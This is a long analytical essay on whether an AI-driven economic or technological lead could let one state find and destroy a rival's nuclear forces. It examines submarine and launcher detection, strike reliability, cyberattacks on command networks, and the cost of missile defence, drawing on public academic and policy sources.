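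In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green drew a related conclusion from the history of American policy. He found that American officials in the later Cold War thought the nuclear balance could still shift and did not treat mutual destruction as permanent. They also thought that competing well could bring peacetime benefits, such as more cohesive alliances.

There is some evidence that the balance did move. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes work by Green and Austin Long on anti-submarine warfare, which found that the Soviet navy was slow to adapt from the 1960s to the 1980s. For part of that period, the American navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise, but Winter-Levy says it was never good enough to destroy them all in a strike.

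Jervis knew that the superpowers had not behaved as he recommended, and he called American nuclear strategy illogical. This is a weak reply to the critics, because if every arms race counts as a mistake, it is hard to see what behaviour could count against the theory. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* offers a better reply. It models a crisis over something that both states value but neither would start a nuclear war to keep. In such a crisis, conventional forces affect both the fighting and the risk of escalation, so two states could sensibly build large armies even if their nuclear arsenals were secure. Some of the Cold War competition is therefore compatible with Jervis's central claim. The effort to find submarines and make missiles more accurate is harder to explain this way.

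Part of the disagreement is over whether destroying most of an enemy's arsenal would help. Winter-Levy says most academics think a first strike that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve nothing useful, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. American governments have long preferred damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is vastly better than losing twenty. In terms of the formula, supporters of damage limitation think money can change D enough to matter in a crisis, while most of their academic opponents think D stays close to its maximum until almost every weapon is gone.

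The critics show that keeping nuclear forces secure takes continuous work, so economic size still matters. A lagging state could lose its deterrent because it could no longer afford to keep up with the leader's attempts to undermine it. But the critics do not show that a rich state can conquer a poor one whose forces are secure.

A different criticism concerns the auction itself. Neither side would choose to destroy itself over a disputed island, so a bid in nuclear risk is believable only if war could start without anyone deciding to start it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose article is the subject of RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, pointed out that the idea of such an accidental great war rests to an extraordinary degree on one reading of the July 1914 crisis. If governments keep control of events, moving missiles creates less danger than the theory implies, and the stronger side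 may be able to ignore such moves.

This criticism is serious for disputes over islands and client states, but much weaker where the regime's survival is at stake, because its rulers might then use nuclear weapons deliberately. Fearon thinks Kim Jong Un might plausibly launch his missiles if he believed he was losing power. Ellsberg also listed ways to make a threat believable without relying on accidents, even when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably to act, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear irrational.

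### What the argument depends on

Deterrence first requires weapons that can survive an attack. Schelling compared two nuclear powers to gunfighters in a Western town, where either can kill the other but only the slower one dies. If a first strike could eliminate the other side's weapons, he wrote, nuclear arms would be ideal for starting a war. A lagging state with vulnerable nuclear forces might therefore be worse off in a crisis than one with none, because its weapons would give the leading state a reason to attack quickly.

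The surviving weapons must also threaten unacceptable damage, and Winter-Levy points out that what counts as unacceptable depends on the stakes. A president who would not risk one city over a trade dispute might risk several if convinced that the lagging state was about to release an engineered disease.

Finally, the lagging state has to care more about the dispute than the leader does. It usually will if the leader threatens its territory or regime. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of his book, Schelling noted that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had stayed up recalculating whether it was worth it. Britain's declaration of war over Poland, however, was a policy decision, and threats that depend on such a decision are harder to make believable.

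However, the leader can choose what to demand. Suppose it asks the lagging state to give up only fishing rights, and the lagging state rates this loss at −5 and nuclear war still at −100. The lagging state's critical risk falls from 80 percent to 5 percent. If the leader's values have not changed, it will now accept the higher risk, about 9 percent, and the lagging state should back down.

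## Whether a much richer state could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a lead in AI to let one country disarm another. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he claims that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. Better sensors and analysis would locate mobile launchers and the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sneak in and sabotage the rival's weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI were improving very quickly.

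Aschenbrenner supports the claim that a much richer state could destroy a rival's nuclear forces mainly with an analogy to the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had. But the coalition could win without destroying every Iraqi tank, whereas a country attacking a nuclear arsenal may lose a city for each missile it misses. Coalition aircraft also hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a single confirmed kill.

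Concern about vulnerable arsenals predates the current interest in AGI. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accurate weapons had made hardened silos less safe and that better remote sensing had made nuclear forces harder to hide. They recommended that the United States improve its counterforce weapons.

### More sensors or better ones

A growth lead lets a country build more of what it already knows how to build, but it doesn't by itself give the country a new way to detect submarines.

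Suppose an underwater sensor can detect a submarine 5 miles away. It covers a circle of about 80 square miles, so watching 30 million square miles of ocean would take at least 380,000 sensors. A leader with fifty times its rival's budget could buy fifty times as many. Increasing each sensor's range sevenfold would expand coverage by about the same factor with no extra sensors, because the area covered grows with the square of the range. If the lagging state then made its submarines quiet enough to halve the range, the leader would need four times as many sensors. If a sensor can't distinguish a submarine from the background at any useful distance, buying more of them achieves very little.

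In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), Govind Pimpale expects most of the danger to come from deploying known technologies in large numbers. He argues that a disarming strike requires satellite surveillance, better guidance and space-based interceptors, which are now too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. AI could cut their unit costs by orders of magnitude. Pimpale assumes AI that can do most routine office work and programming by the mid-2030s, but not superintelligence. He estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could be ready to strike in two to five years. However, his analysis is qualitative, and governments keep much of the information needed to check it secret.

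Rivals would also notice new sensors or satellites more easily than better software, so a software improvement might be more likely to take them by surprise. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that other states would see a country filling the ocean with sensors and would have time to respond. They might not notice if the same country suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collected.

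### Submarines

Navies rely largely on sound to find submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, the ocean distorts it on the way, and growing ship traffic adds noise that can mask a quiet submarine.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues. According to Winter-Levy, these might include sonar recordings, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field, and faint surface wakes that satellite radar might detect. One clue could easily be a false alarm, but several in the same place would be more convincing. Eli Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found a real improvement only where AI processed passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, and even that was gradual. He saw no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can hide today.

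The ability to build many drones would matter more if they could follow submarines instead of searching the whole ocean for them. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to find and follow submarines on patrol. A drone that detected a submarine leaving port would only have to stay near it. A lagging state may have only a few submarines at sea, so the richer state could assign hundreds of drones to each.

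Winter-Levy doubts that drones could track submarines reliably. Most drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and an enemy could sabotage sensors in contested waters. A country with fifty times its rival's output could overcome some of these problems by building replacements and running the drones in shifts. But Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay close to home, where their own navies could hunt the drones. The American navy was able to track Soviet submarines in large part because they were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic.

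Lieber and Press's argument has been hardest to apply to submarines. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. This objection covers only American submarines, and a lagging state's might be noisier and so easier to detect.

A new way of detecting submarines could change this. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The following decade would then bring progress that would otherwise have taken a century. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first went on patrol, detection science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that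 submarine retired.

The paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't predict dates, but it does identify one way it might begin. Superconducting detectors are exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they are awkward to use at sea because they work only when very cold. AI is beginning to help researchers look for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. The magnetic field of a compact object weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive would reach only ten times as far, and natural magnetic noise might drown out the signal before that. Still, ten times the range would cut the number of sensors needed by a factor of a hundred.

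Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution is much more confident in submarines. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects them to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) notes that the geography and physics of the oceans limit tracking, and that navies can use the same advances in sensing, autonomy and communication to protect their submarines from the vehicles hunting them. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) considered the technology likely to exist by the 2050s and warned that keeping submarines hidden might become impossible.

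These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, since Stefanick's 20-year forecast ends in 2045. The OpenAI scenario is a bigger challenge to his forecast. If research went ten times faster, 20 years of progress in sensing would take two. But the ocean would be just as large and noisy, and the leader would still need time to test the new sensors at sea and build them in large numbers. Known methods give little reason to expect that a leader could find every submarine. It is much harder to predict whether it could after several decades' worth of new science.

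### Mobile launchers

A satellite can photograph a missile truck on an open road, but keeping track of the truck is difficult. Half an hour after a sighting, a truck that can drive at 40 miles an hour could be anywhere within 20 miles, an area of about 1,250 square miles. Three minutes after a sighting, the area is about 13 square miles. Roads and terrain would reduce both areas.

Money helps more in the search for mobile launchers than in the search for submarines. Crews have usually moved their launchers in short bursts at night or under cloud, but radar satellites can detect launchers in both conditions. If ten times as many satellites cut the gap between sightings to a tenth, the area where each launcher could be hiding would shrink to a hundredth. By contrast, ten times as many underwater sensors would cover only ten times as much ocean.

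AI would help an attacker find missile launchers in satellite images. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Many Chinese launchers have appeared in parades through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. Most public studies assume that an attacker would use nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. Narrowing that area would therefore reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy each launcher, and a rich country could also build more warheads.

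For these reasons, mobile launchers look more exposed to a growth lead than submarines do. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think a combination of new technologies could allow a state to track both persistently, though the same technologies might also help the forces survive. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, describes the worst outcome, in which states could no longer be sure of striking back because sensors and data analysis had exposed their mobile missiles and submarines.

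An attacker would still need to find all the launchers deep inside enemy territory and destroy them, along with the rest of the arsenal, within minutes or hours. Meanwhile, the launchers' crews would use decoys and cover to confuse the attacker. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI could locate most launchers that had left their garrisons, but some could still fire. He considers a surprise attack in peacetime more feasible, since Russia and China normally keep their launchers parked.

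### Silos

The locations of missile silos are already known, so better sensors would help a richer state little against them. More accurate weapons would help more. Blast weakens so quickly with distance that halving a warhead's average miss distance does about as much against a concrete silo as making its explosive yield eight times larger.

Silos are also the easiest nuclear forces to overwhelm by building more weapons. If the lagging state had 300 silos, the leader could aim two warheads at each with a force of 600, about a third of the number the United States deploys today. The leader could build thousands more. The lagging state could dig more silos, but over time the leader could probably afford enough warheads to target those too.

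The lagging state could still fire its missiles before the leader's warheads land. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale argues that weapons launched from submarines near the coast or from orbit could arrive in less than ten minutes, before the lagging state's government could assess the attack and order a launch. But moving submarines that close or putting weapons in orbit could alert the lagging state. Either way, its missiles in silos would depend on the networks that carry warnings and launch orders.

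### Command networks

An attacker that can't destroy every weapon might try to stop launch orders from reaching the rest. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, ground radars, command centres and radio links. Some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI would add little against such a bunker, because it would be hard to destroy even if the attacker knew exactly where it was.

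Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks. Pruet and colleagues mention cybersecurity as a field where AI might become extraordinarily capable even if it remains less impressive elsewhere. A richer state could also pay for the computing power to run huge numbers of AI programs that look for software flaws. But those programs would need a copy of the rival's software or a good model of it, and states guard such information closely. A hacker who broke in might also have to keep access undetected for a long time.

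James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, recommends that states respond by disconnecting their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. This would not protect the systems completely, because the Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached computers with no internet connection, and submarines and mobile launchers have to receive some messages by radio. Fearon thinks encryption combined with printed tables of random codes could protect those radio links.

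He also points out that the damage would probably be temporary. An attacker that had cut the rival's communications would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored contact. Some states have prepared for losing contact altogether. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the commander decides that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

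A cyberattack would therefore be most useful for delaying the response. Winter-Levy suggests it could give the attacker time to find submarines and launchers. Even a 20-minute delay could also keep missiles in their silos until the attacker's warheads arrived.

### How reliable a complete strike would have to be

Suppose the lagging state has 300 launchers and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 300 is about 5 percent (0.99^300).

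| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

In the earlier crisis example, the leading country would accept at most a 9 percent risk of nuclear disaster. If a single surviving launcher counts as a disaster, the country would need a reliability of about 99.97 percent against each target. It would also have to succeed against every part of the arsenal. If it had a 90 percent chance of eliminating all the submarines, and the same chance for the launchers and for the silos, its chance of eliminating everything would be only 73 percent.

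A rich country could make its attack more reliable by aiming more warheads at each launcher. If one warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a launcher, two have a 99 percent chance and three have a 99.9 percent chance, as long as they fail independently. But all three will miss if the launcher isn't where the attacker thinks it is. If the attacker has the right location for each launcher only 99 percent of the time, its chance of destroying all 300 is at most about 5 percent however many warheads it uses, and it would need better information about their locations to raise that limit.

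The 5 percent figure assumes that attacks on different launchers fail independently, but real failures often have a common cause. A software error might misdirect every missile of one type, or one leak might prompt the lagging state to move all its launchers. Suppose the 300 launchers belong to 30 units of ten, and the attack on each unit destroys either all ten or none. With the same 99 percent reliability, the chance of destroying all 300 rises from 5 percent to 74 percent. The average number of survivors is still three, but if any launchers survive, at least ten do. If all 300 attacks succeed or fail together, the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying every launcher and a 1 percent chance of destroying none.

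For a given average reliability, shared failures make a perfect strike more likely, but an imperfect strike misses more targets on average. Shared failures can also add to the ordinary ones, which makes a perfect strike less likely. If each attack is 99.9 percent reliable but there is also a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw ruins the whole operation, the chance of complete success falls from 74 percent to 67 percent. Building more missiles with the same flaw wouldn't reduce that 10 percent risk.

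### The confidence a leader would need

Nobody would know these percentages in advance. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani doubted that a president who was told an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty would simply believe it, or be sure enough to act on it. The president would also have to be certain that no attempt to deceive the system had worked. Winter-Levy added that the president would be launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. He noted that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons.

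Fearon thinks the lack of a real test is a fundamental problem. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and he can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance that they would all work. Computer simulations would depend on many assumptions about the enemy. AGI might improve the simulations, but its users would struggle to tell whether the new forecasts were better or badly misleading.

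To be 95 percent confident that an attack on a single launcher fails less than once in a thousand attempts, the leader would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. A very rich country could afford to build thousands of imitation launchers for its forces to hunt. But the trials would test its forces only against the enemy it had imagined, and the lagging state might have weapons or procedures that the leader had not discovered.

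Fearon's argument applies less strongly to finding weapons than to destroying them. The leading state can test its tracking in peacetime by predicting where a submarine will surface or which garrison a launcher will return to. Years of correct predictions would justify some confidence, but they would not show whether the state could hit every weapon at once, or whether its rival had submarines and hidden weapons that it had never tracked.

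Even a poor chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack, as the case of North Korea suggested. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school that holds this view. Such a chance would probably deter a leading state from a planned attack in peacetime, but it might not in a crisis if that state thought its rival was about to launch. Fearon considers a premeditated strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. In such a crisis, a leading state that expected to destroy most of its rival's arsenal might attack even if it was not confident of destroying all of it.

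### Sensor fusion and unknown methods

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that even a very advanced AI could find all of a rival's nuclear forces. In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he disputes predictions that AI will make sensor fusion, the combining of data from different sensors, good enough for a disarming strike. The Arms Control Association's review of the book quotes one such prediction by Paul Bracken, who expected deep learning to fuse data from many kinds of sensors and finally give armies "splendid situational awareness".

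Geist argues, in Fearon's summary, that when information is missing and the situation is complex, some problems are too hard for any possible computer. For example, if three sensors each report 20 contacts, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match up the reports that might refer to the same objects. No known method is guaranteed to find the best match efficiently in every problem of this kind as the number of contacts grows. Good approximate methods exist and may be enough to find most targets, but they are less reassuring to an attacker that must find all of them.

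Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) summarises Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", producing deception faster than the other side can see through it. Winter-Levy thinks the fusion problem is very hard but isn't sure he would call it computationally intractable.

One objection is that these limits apply only to methods we already know. Geist's argument concerns ambiguous data, and a sensor that could clearly identify a submarine from 100 miles away would leave much less ambiguity. Winter-Levy acknowledges that AI might invent methods nobody can anticipate. Aschenbrenner relies more heavily on this possibility and suggests that a superintelligence might find a way to deactivate all of a rival's nuclear weapons remotely.

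Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they play. He says that if AGI could do anything physics allows, no policy could protect against it, and racing to build it would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what AGI could not do, such as break the laws of physics or predict a private coin toss. A commander could therefore keep patrol routes unpredictable by choosing them at random.

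His objection is a good reason not to base policy on a weapon that nobody can describe, but it doesn't show that such a weapon is unlikely. Pruet and colleagues note that several of the most disruptive recent discoveries, including the gene-editing tool CRISPR and capable generative AI, came as a surprise. A country with billions of automated researchers might produce such surprises more often. If it invented a new sensor, the leader would still have to put enough of them in the right places, and then destroy everything they found before the lagging state could fire.

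## Missile defence and the cost of each side's next move

If the leading country's counterforce strike missed a few missiles, it could try to shoot them down in flight. Pimpale thinks a first strike would be viable only with such a defence, but he calls current ones grossly inadequate. The United States has 44 interceptors for intercontinental missiles, and he puts the accuracy of each at 55 percent. If shots succeed or fail independently, it would have to fire six at each warhead for a 99 percent chance of hitting it, so 44 interceptors would be enough for about seven warheads.

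A country with fifty times its rival's output could buy far more interceptors. But the rival could respond by building more missiles, so the result depends on how much each side's next move costs.

### Nitze's test

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one against the country with the interceptors. Here, that is the country with the AI-driven growth lead, even if it started the war.

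The idea comes from the Cold War debate over missile defence. Opponents argued that the Soviet Union could add warheads more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors, so building a defence would cause an arms race and leave American cities no safer. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to a small defence. The debate revived in 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme meant to protect the United States from Soviet missiles.

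Two years later Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set two conditions for deploying whatever the programme produced. The defences had to be able to survive an attack on them, and they had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding defences had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome them.

A missile shield passes Nitze's test if its owner can stop each additional missile for less than the missile's price. Money already spent does not count, so a shield that cost a trillion dollars to set up could pass while a much cheaper one failed.

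A rich enough country could fail the test and still win by continuing to pay. Growth could therefore help the leader either by letting it afford a bad cost ratio or by making interceptors cheaper to produce, which would improve the ratio.

### Outspending a bad ratio

If the ratio is ten to one and both countries spend the same share of output, the leader needs an economy ten times as large as its rival's. Starting from equality, a leader that doubled its output every year would reach that lead in about 3.3 years if its rival didn't grow at all, and in about 6.6 years if its rival doubled its output every two years.

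The two countries need not spend the same share, however. In general,

leader's share = ratio × lagging state's share / relative size

where relative size is the leader's output divided by the lagging state's. With a fifty-to-one lead and a ratio of ten to one, the leader spends 0.2 percent of its output for every 1 percent that the lagging state spends on missiles. A regime that feared for its survival might spend 5 percent, but the leader could match that with 1 percent. At ten to one, then, a large growth lead easily overcomes the disadvantage.

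The leader also has to pay for a defence against the missiles its rival already owns. At $10 million per missile, a defence against 300 missiles would cost $3 billion, which the United States could afford today. Real missile defences cost far more, so a cost ratio of ten to one must be much too favourable to the defence.

### Cheaper interceptors

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could reverse the ratio. If AI did most of the intellectual work of making weapons in the leading country, an interceptor might cost $100,000 while the lagging state still paid $1 million for a missile. The leader would then spend ten cents to counter each dollar the lagging state spent on missiles, and it would pass Nitze's test without a larger economy.

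He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. But in his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would leave it at $1 million, the same price as the missile.

His main evidence comes from the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American companies that build and launch rockets.

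| Type of spending | Share of total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis, plus test facilities and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials, bought-in parts |

If AI eliminated the costs in the first two rows, 31 to 51 percent of the companies' costs would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. To reduce the total by a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut production costs by two thirds to four fifths.

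Cheaper parts could provide some of that. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to determine their orientation. One can cost over $100,000, though its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the price covers testing and development, which the supplier must recover from few sales. Suppose production makes up 40 percent of a company's costs, and parts make up half of that. If AI cut the price of those parts by 95 percent, and research and administration were free, total costs would fall almost fivefold.

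Nitze's test measures the cost of one more interceptor, however, and the accounts are a poor guide to that. Rocket Lab and Firefly are developing new rockets and make few of them, so research takes up an unusually large part of their budgets. A manufacturer of 100,000 interceptors would spread its research costs over so many units that they would add little to the price of each, with or without AI. Most of the remaining cost would be materials and factory work. Reducing it substantially would probably require the robots that Pimpale leaves out of his forecast, along with the ordinary economies of mass production.

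Military equipment may offer more room for savings than commercial rockets. Pimpale points out that defence contractors do extra paperwork and pay more for staff with security clearances, whereas a government would have to clear an AI system only once. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) report in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that the US Navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptor costs almost $30 million. A tenfold saving would cut that to $3 million, and reaching $100,000 would take a 300-fold saving.

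Even today's prices would be tolerable if each interceptor stopped one missile. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised 2025) puts the price of an additional intercontinental missile at about $20 million, based on the American Minuteman III. If one $30 million interceptor were enough to stop it, the defence would spend only $1.50 for each dollar the attacker spent. The ratio is much worse in practice because the defence needs many interceptors for each missile, especially if they are based in space.

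### Why most interceptors in orbit are out of position

A missile is easiest to see in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, while its engines are burning. A hit then can also destroy all the warheads and decoys before the missile releases them. But interceptors on land or at sea generally can't get close enough to missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. Interceptors in low orbit can, but each one circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it can't stay above a missile base.

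Lair and colleagues calculate how many orbiting interceptors it would take to cover the silo field at Hami in western China. They assume the missiles' engines burn for 190 seconds. An interceptor that fires 30 seconds after a launch has 160 seconds to reach the missile before its engines burn out, and at 2.5 miles a second it can travel 400 miles in that time. Adding the radius of the silo field gives a circle of about 540,000 square miles from which an interceptor could reach a missile. The satellites' orbits cover a band of about 133 million square miles, so on average one interceptor in 250 is inside the circle. Hami has 110 silos, so keeping one interceptor in range for each silo would take about 27,000 in orbit, more than two and a half times the number of satellites in SpaceX's Starlink network.

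The American Physical Society makes stricter assumptions. It requires enough interceptors to be in range at every moment, whereas Lair and colleagues' formula gives an average, and it accounts for the time an interceptor takes to accelerate. Its estimates are for two North Korean missiles: the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds.

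| Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit, no time to decide | Interceptors in orbit, 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuelled | at least 400 | at least 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuelled | about 4,000 | about 5,500 |
| One solid-fuelled | at least 1,600 | at least 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuelled | about 16,000 | about 36,000 |

These figures are optimistic. They assume that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and they are for a system that leaves Alaska and some northern American cities undefended. People would also have no time to decide whether to fire, so the interceptors would fire almost automatically, perhaps at a harmless space launch.

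The number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together, with each additional missile requiring hundreds or thousands more. If launches are at least 200 seconds apart, other interceptors move into range in time to meet each missile. The attacker therefore has good reason to launch all its missiles at once.

An additional missile costs the leader most if the lagging state puts it close to its other missiles and launches it at the same time. Interceptors too far from Hami to stop a launch there are passing over other places, so the same constellation already gives some cover against missiles launched from another continent or ocean. The lagging state would do better against this defence by concentrating its missiles, although concentrated missiles are usually easier targets for a first strike.

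### A realistic ratio

At the prices the American Physical Society uses, the 5,500 interceptors needed against ten liquid-fuelled missiles cost $100 billion to $180 billion. That is $10 billion to $18 billion for each $20 million missile, or 500 to 900 times the missile's cost. The physicists round this up to about 1,000 times.

Those prices come from a 2012 study, and launch has become much cheaper since. Starlink planned to build and launch its satellites for about $3 million a tonne. At that rate, a 600-kilogram interceptor satellite would cost about $1.8 million. The next table compares several assumptions. Every case assumes a $20 million missile, and those that use the American Physical Society's interceptor numbers also assume a decision time of 30 seconds. The last column shows how many times the leader's economy would have to double before it could match the rival's spending with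 the same share of output, if the two economies start equal and the rival's doesn't grow.

| Assumption | Cost to stop one more missile | Ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society's prices, liquid fuel | $10–18 billion | 500–900 to 1 | 9.0–9.8 |
| Starlink's cost per tonne, solid fuel | $6.5 billion | 320 to 1 | 8.3 |
| Starlink's cost per tonne, liquid fuel | $1 billion | 50 to 1 | 5.6 |
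| $100,000 an interceptor, solid fuel | $360 million | 18 to 1 | 4.2 |
| $100,000 an interceptor, liquid fuel | $50 million | 2.5 to 1 | 1.3 |

The leader fails Nitze's test in every row of the table, even with Pimpale's $100,000 interceptor. If the missile cost $1 million, as in his example, the ratios in the last two rows would rise to 360 to one and 50 to one. His favourable ratio of one to ten holds only if the interceptor is always in the right place.

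Putting an interceptor in orbit for $100,000 may also be impossible. Lair and colleagues calculate that a satellite carrying a 2.5-mile-a-second interceptor would weigh about 715 kilograms. At $500 a kilogram, well below current prices, launching it would cost about $360,000. Elon Musk has talked of launching cargo for $20 a kilogram, which would remove that obstacle, but the builders would still have to make a satellite with its own rocket, sensors and fuel for less than $100,000.

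The missile's price is uncertain as well. The Minuteman III is an old design, and a new missile with its warhead, silo and crew could cost several times as much. If the total came to $100 million, every ratio in the table would fall by four fifths. But satellites in such low orbits last only about five years, while a missile can sit in a silo for decades. Over 20 years, the leader would have to buy its constellation about four times.

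With technology close to today's, it therefore seems realistic that defence would cost several hundred times as much as the missiles it counters, or perhaps fifty times as much with satellites as cheap as Starlink's. Much lower ratios would need large advances in manufacturing. A leader whose economy was fifty times the size of its rival's could afford a ratio in the middle of this range but not at the top. At 500 to one, it would have to spend 10 percent of its output on defence for each 1 percent of output its rival spent on missiles.

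The calculation changes if the lagging state has already lost most of its arsenal and cannot add to it quickly. Suppose one submarine survives with 16 solid-fuelled missiles and fires them all from the same spot. The leader would need 3,600 interceptors per missile, or 57,600 in total, which would cost about $100 billion at Starlink's price per tonne. The ratio is very unfavourable to the leader, but it could easily afford the interceptors.

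### Brilliant Pebbles

The United States came close to building such a system at the end of the Cold War. Brilliant Pebbles, which grew out of Reagan's programme, would have put 4,600 small interceptors in orbit in its first phase. Each would have sat inside a "life jacket", a satellite body that supplied power and information until the interceptor flew out. The designer's price estimate was equivalent to between $2.7 million and $3.5 million each in today's money.

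In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two American weapons physicists, claimed that the system would be cost-effective at the margin, as Nitze had required. They based its size on the Soviet SS-18, a missile with ten warheads, and assumed that interceptors would have 600 seconds to reach it. Lair and colleagues checked the time using data on the Dnepr, a space rocket that Russia made from the same missile, and found that its engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. For the rest of the 600 seconds, the missile would be releasing its warheads, so an interceptor that arrived after 595 seconds might stop only one of the ten.

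Canavan and Teller assumed interceptors that flew at nearly four miles a second. An interceptor fired after 30 seconds could travel more than 2,100 miles within the 600 seconds they assumed, but only about 800 miles before the SS-18's engines stopped. With the shorter time, each interceptor could cover only about a seventh of the area, so the system would need seven times as many. Most of the case for the system's cost-effectiveness depended on the 600-second assumption.

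The physicist Richard Garwin replied that the Soviet Union could shorten the burn time further. He thought a solid-fuelled missile that burned for only 100 seconds would weigh 5 percent more than an ordinary one. In the Hami example, the leader would need nearly five times as many interceptors if the burn time fell from 190 to 100 seconds. If the missile's price rose in line with its weight, the lagging state would spend an extra $1 million on each missile, and the leader's costs would rise almost fivefold.

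Brilliant Pebbles also struggled to meet Nitze's other condition. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found a cost ratio of about 40 to one in favour of small ground-launched weapons that could shoot down undefended Pebbles. Lair and colleagues think the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study. A very rich leading country might also be able to replace the interceptors it lost, but not immediately, and an attacker would need a gap in the constellation for only a few minutes. The United States cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

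### Why a few leaks are enough

A missile that gets past the interceptors in orbit still has to get past any others along its route. Successive layers can reduce leakage, the share of warheads that reach their targets, because each layer faces only what the previous one missed. If three layers each independently stop 80 percent of the warheads that reach them, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, get through.

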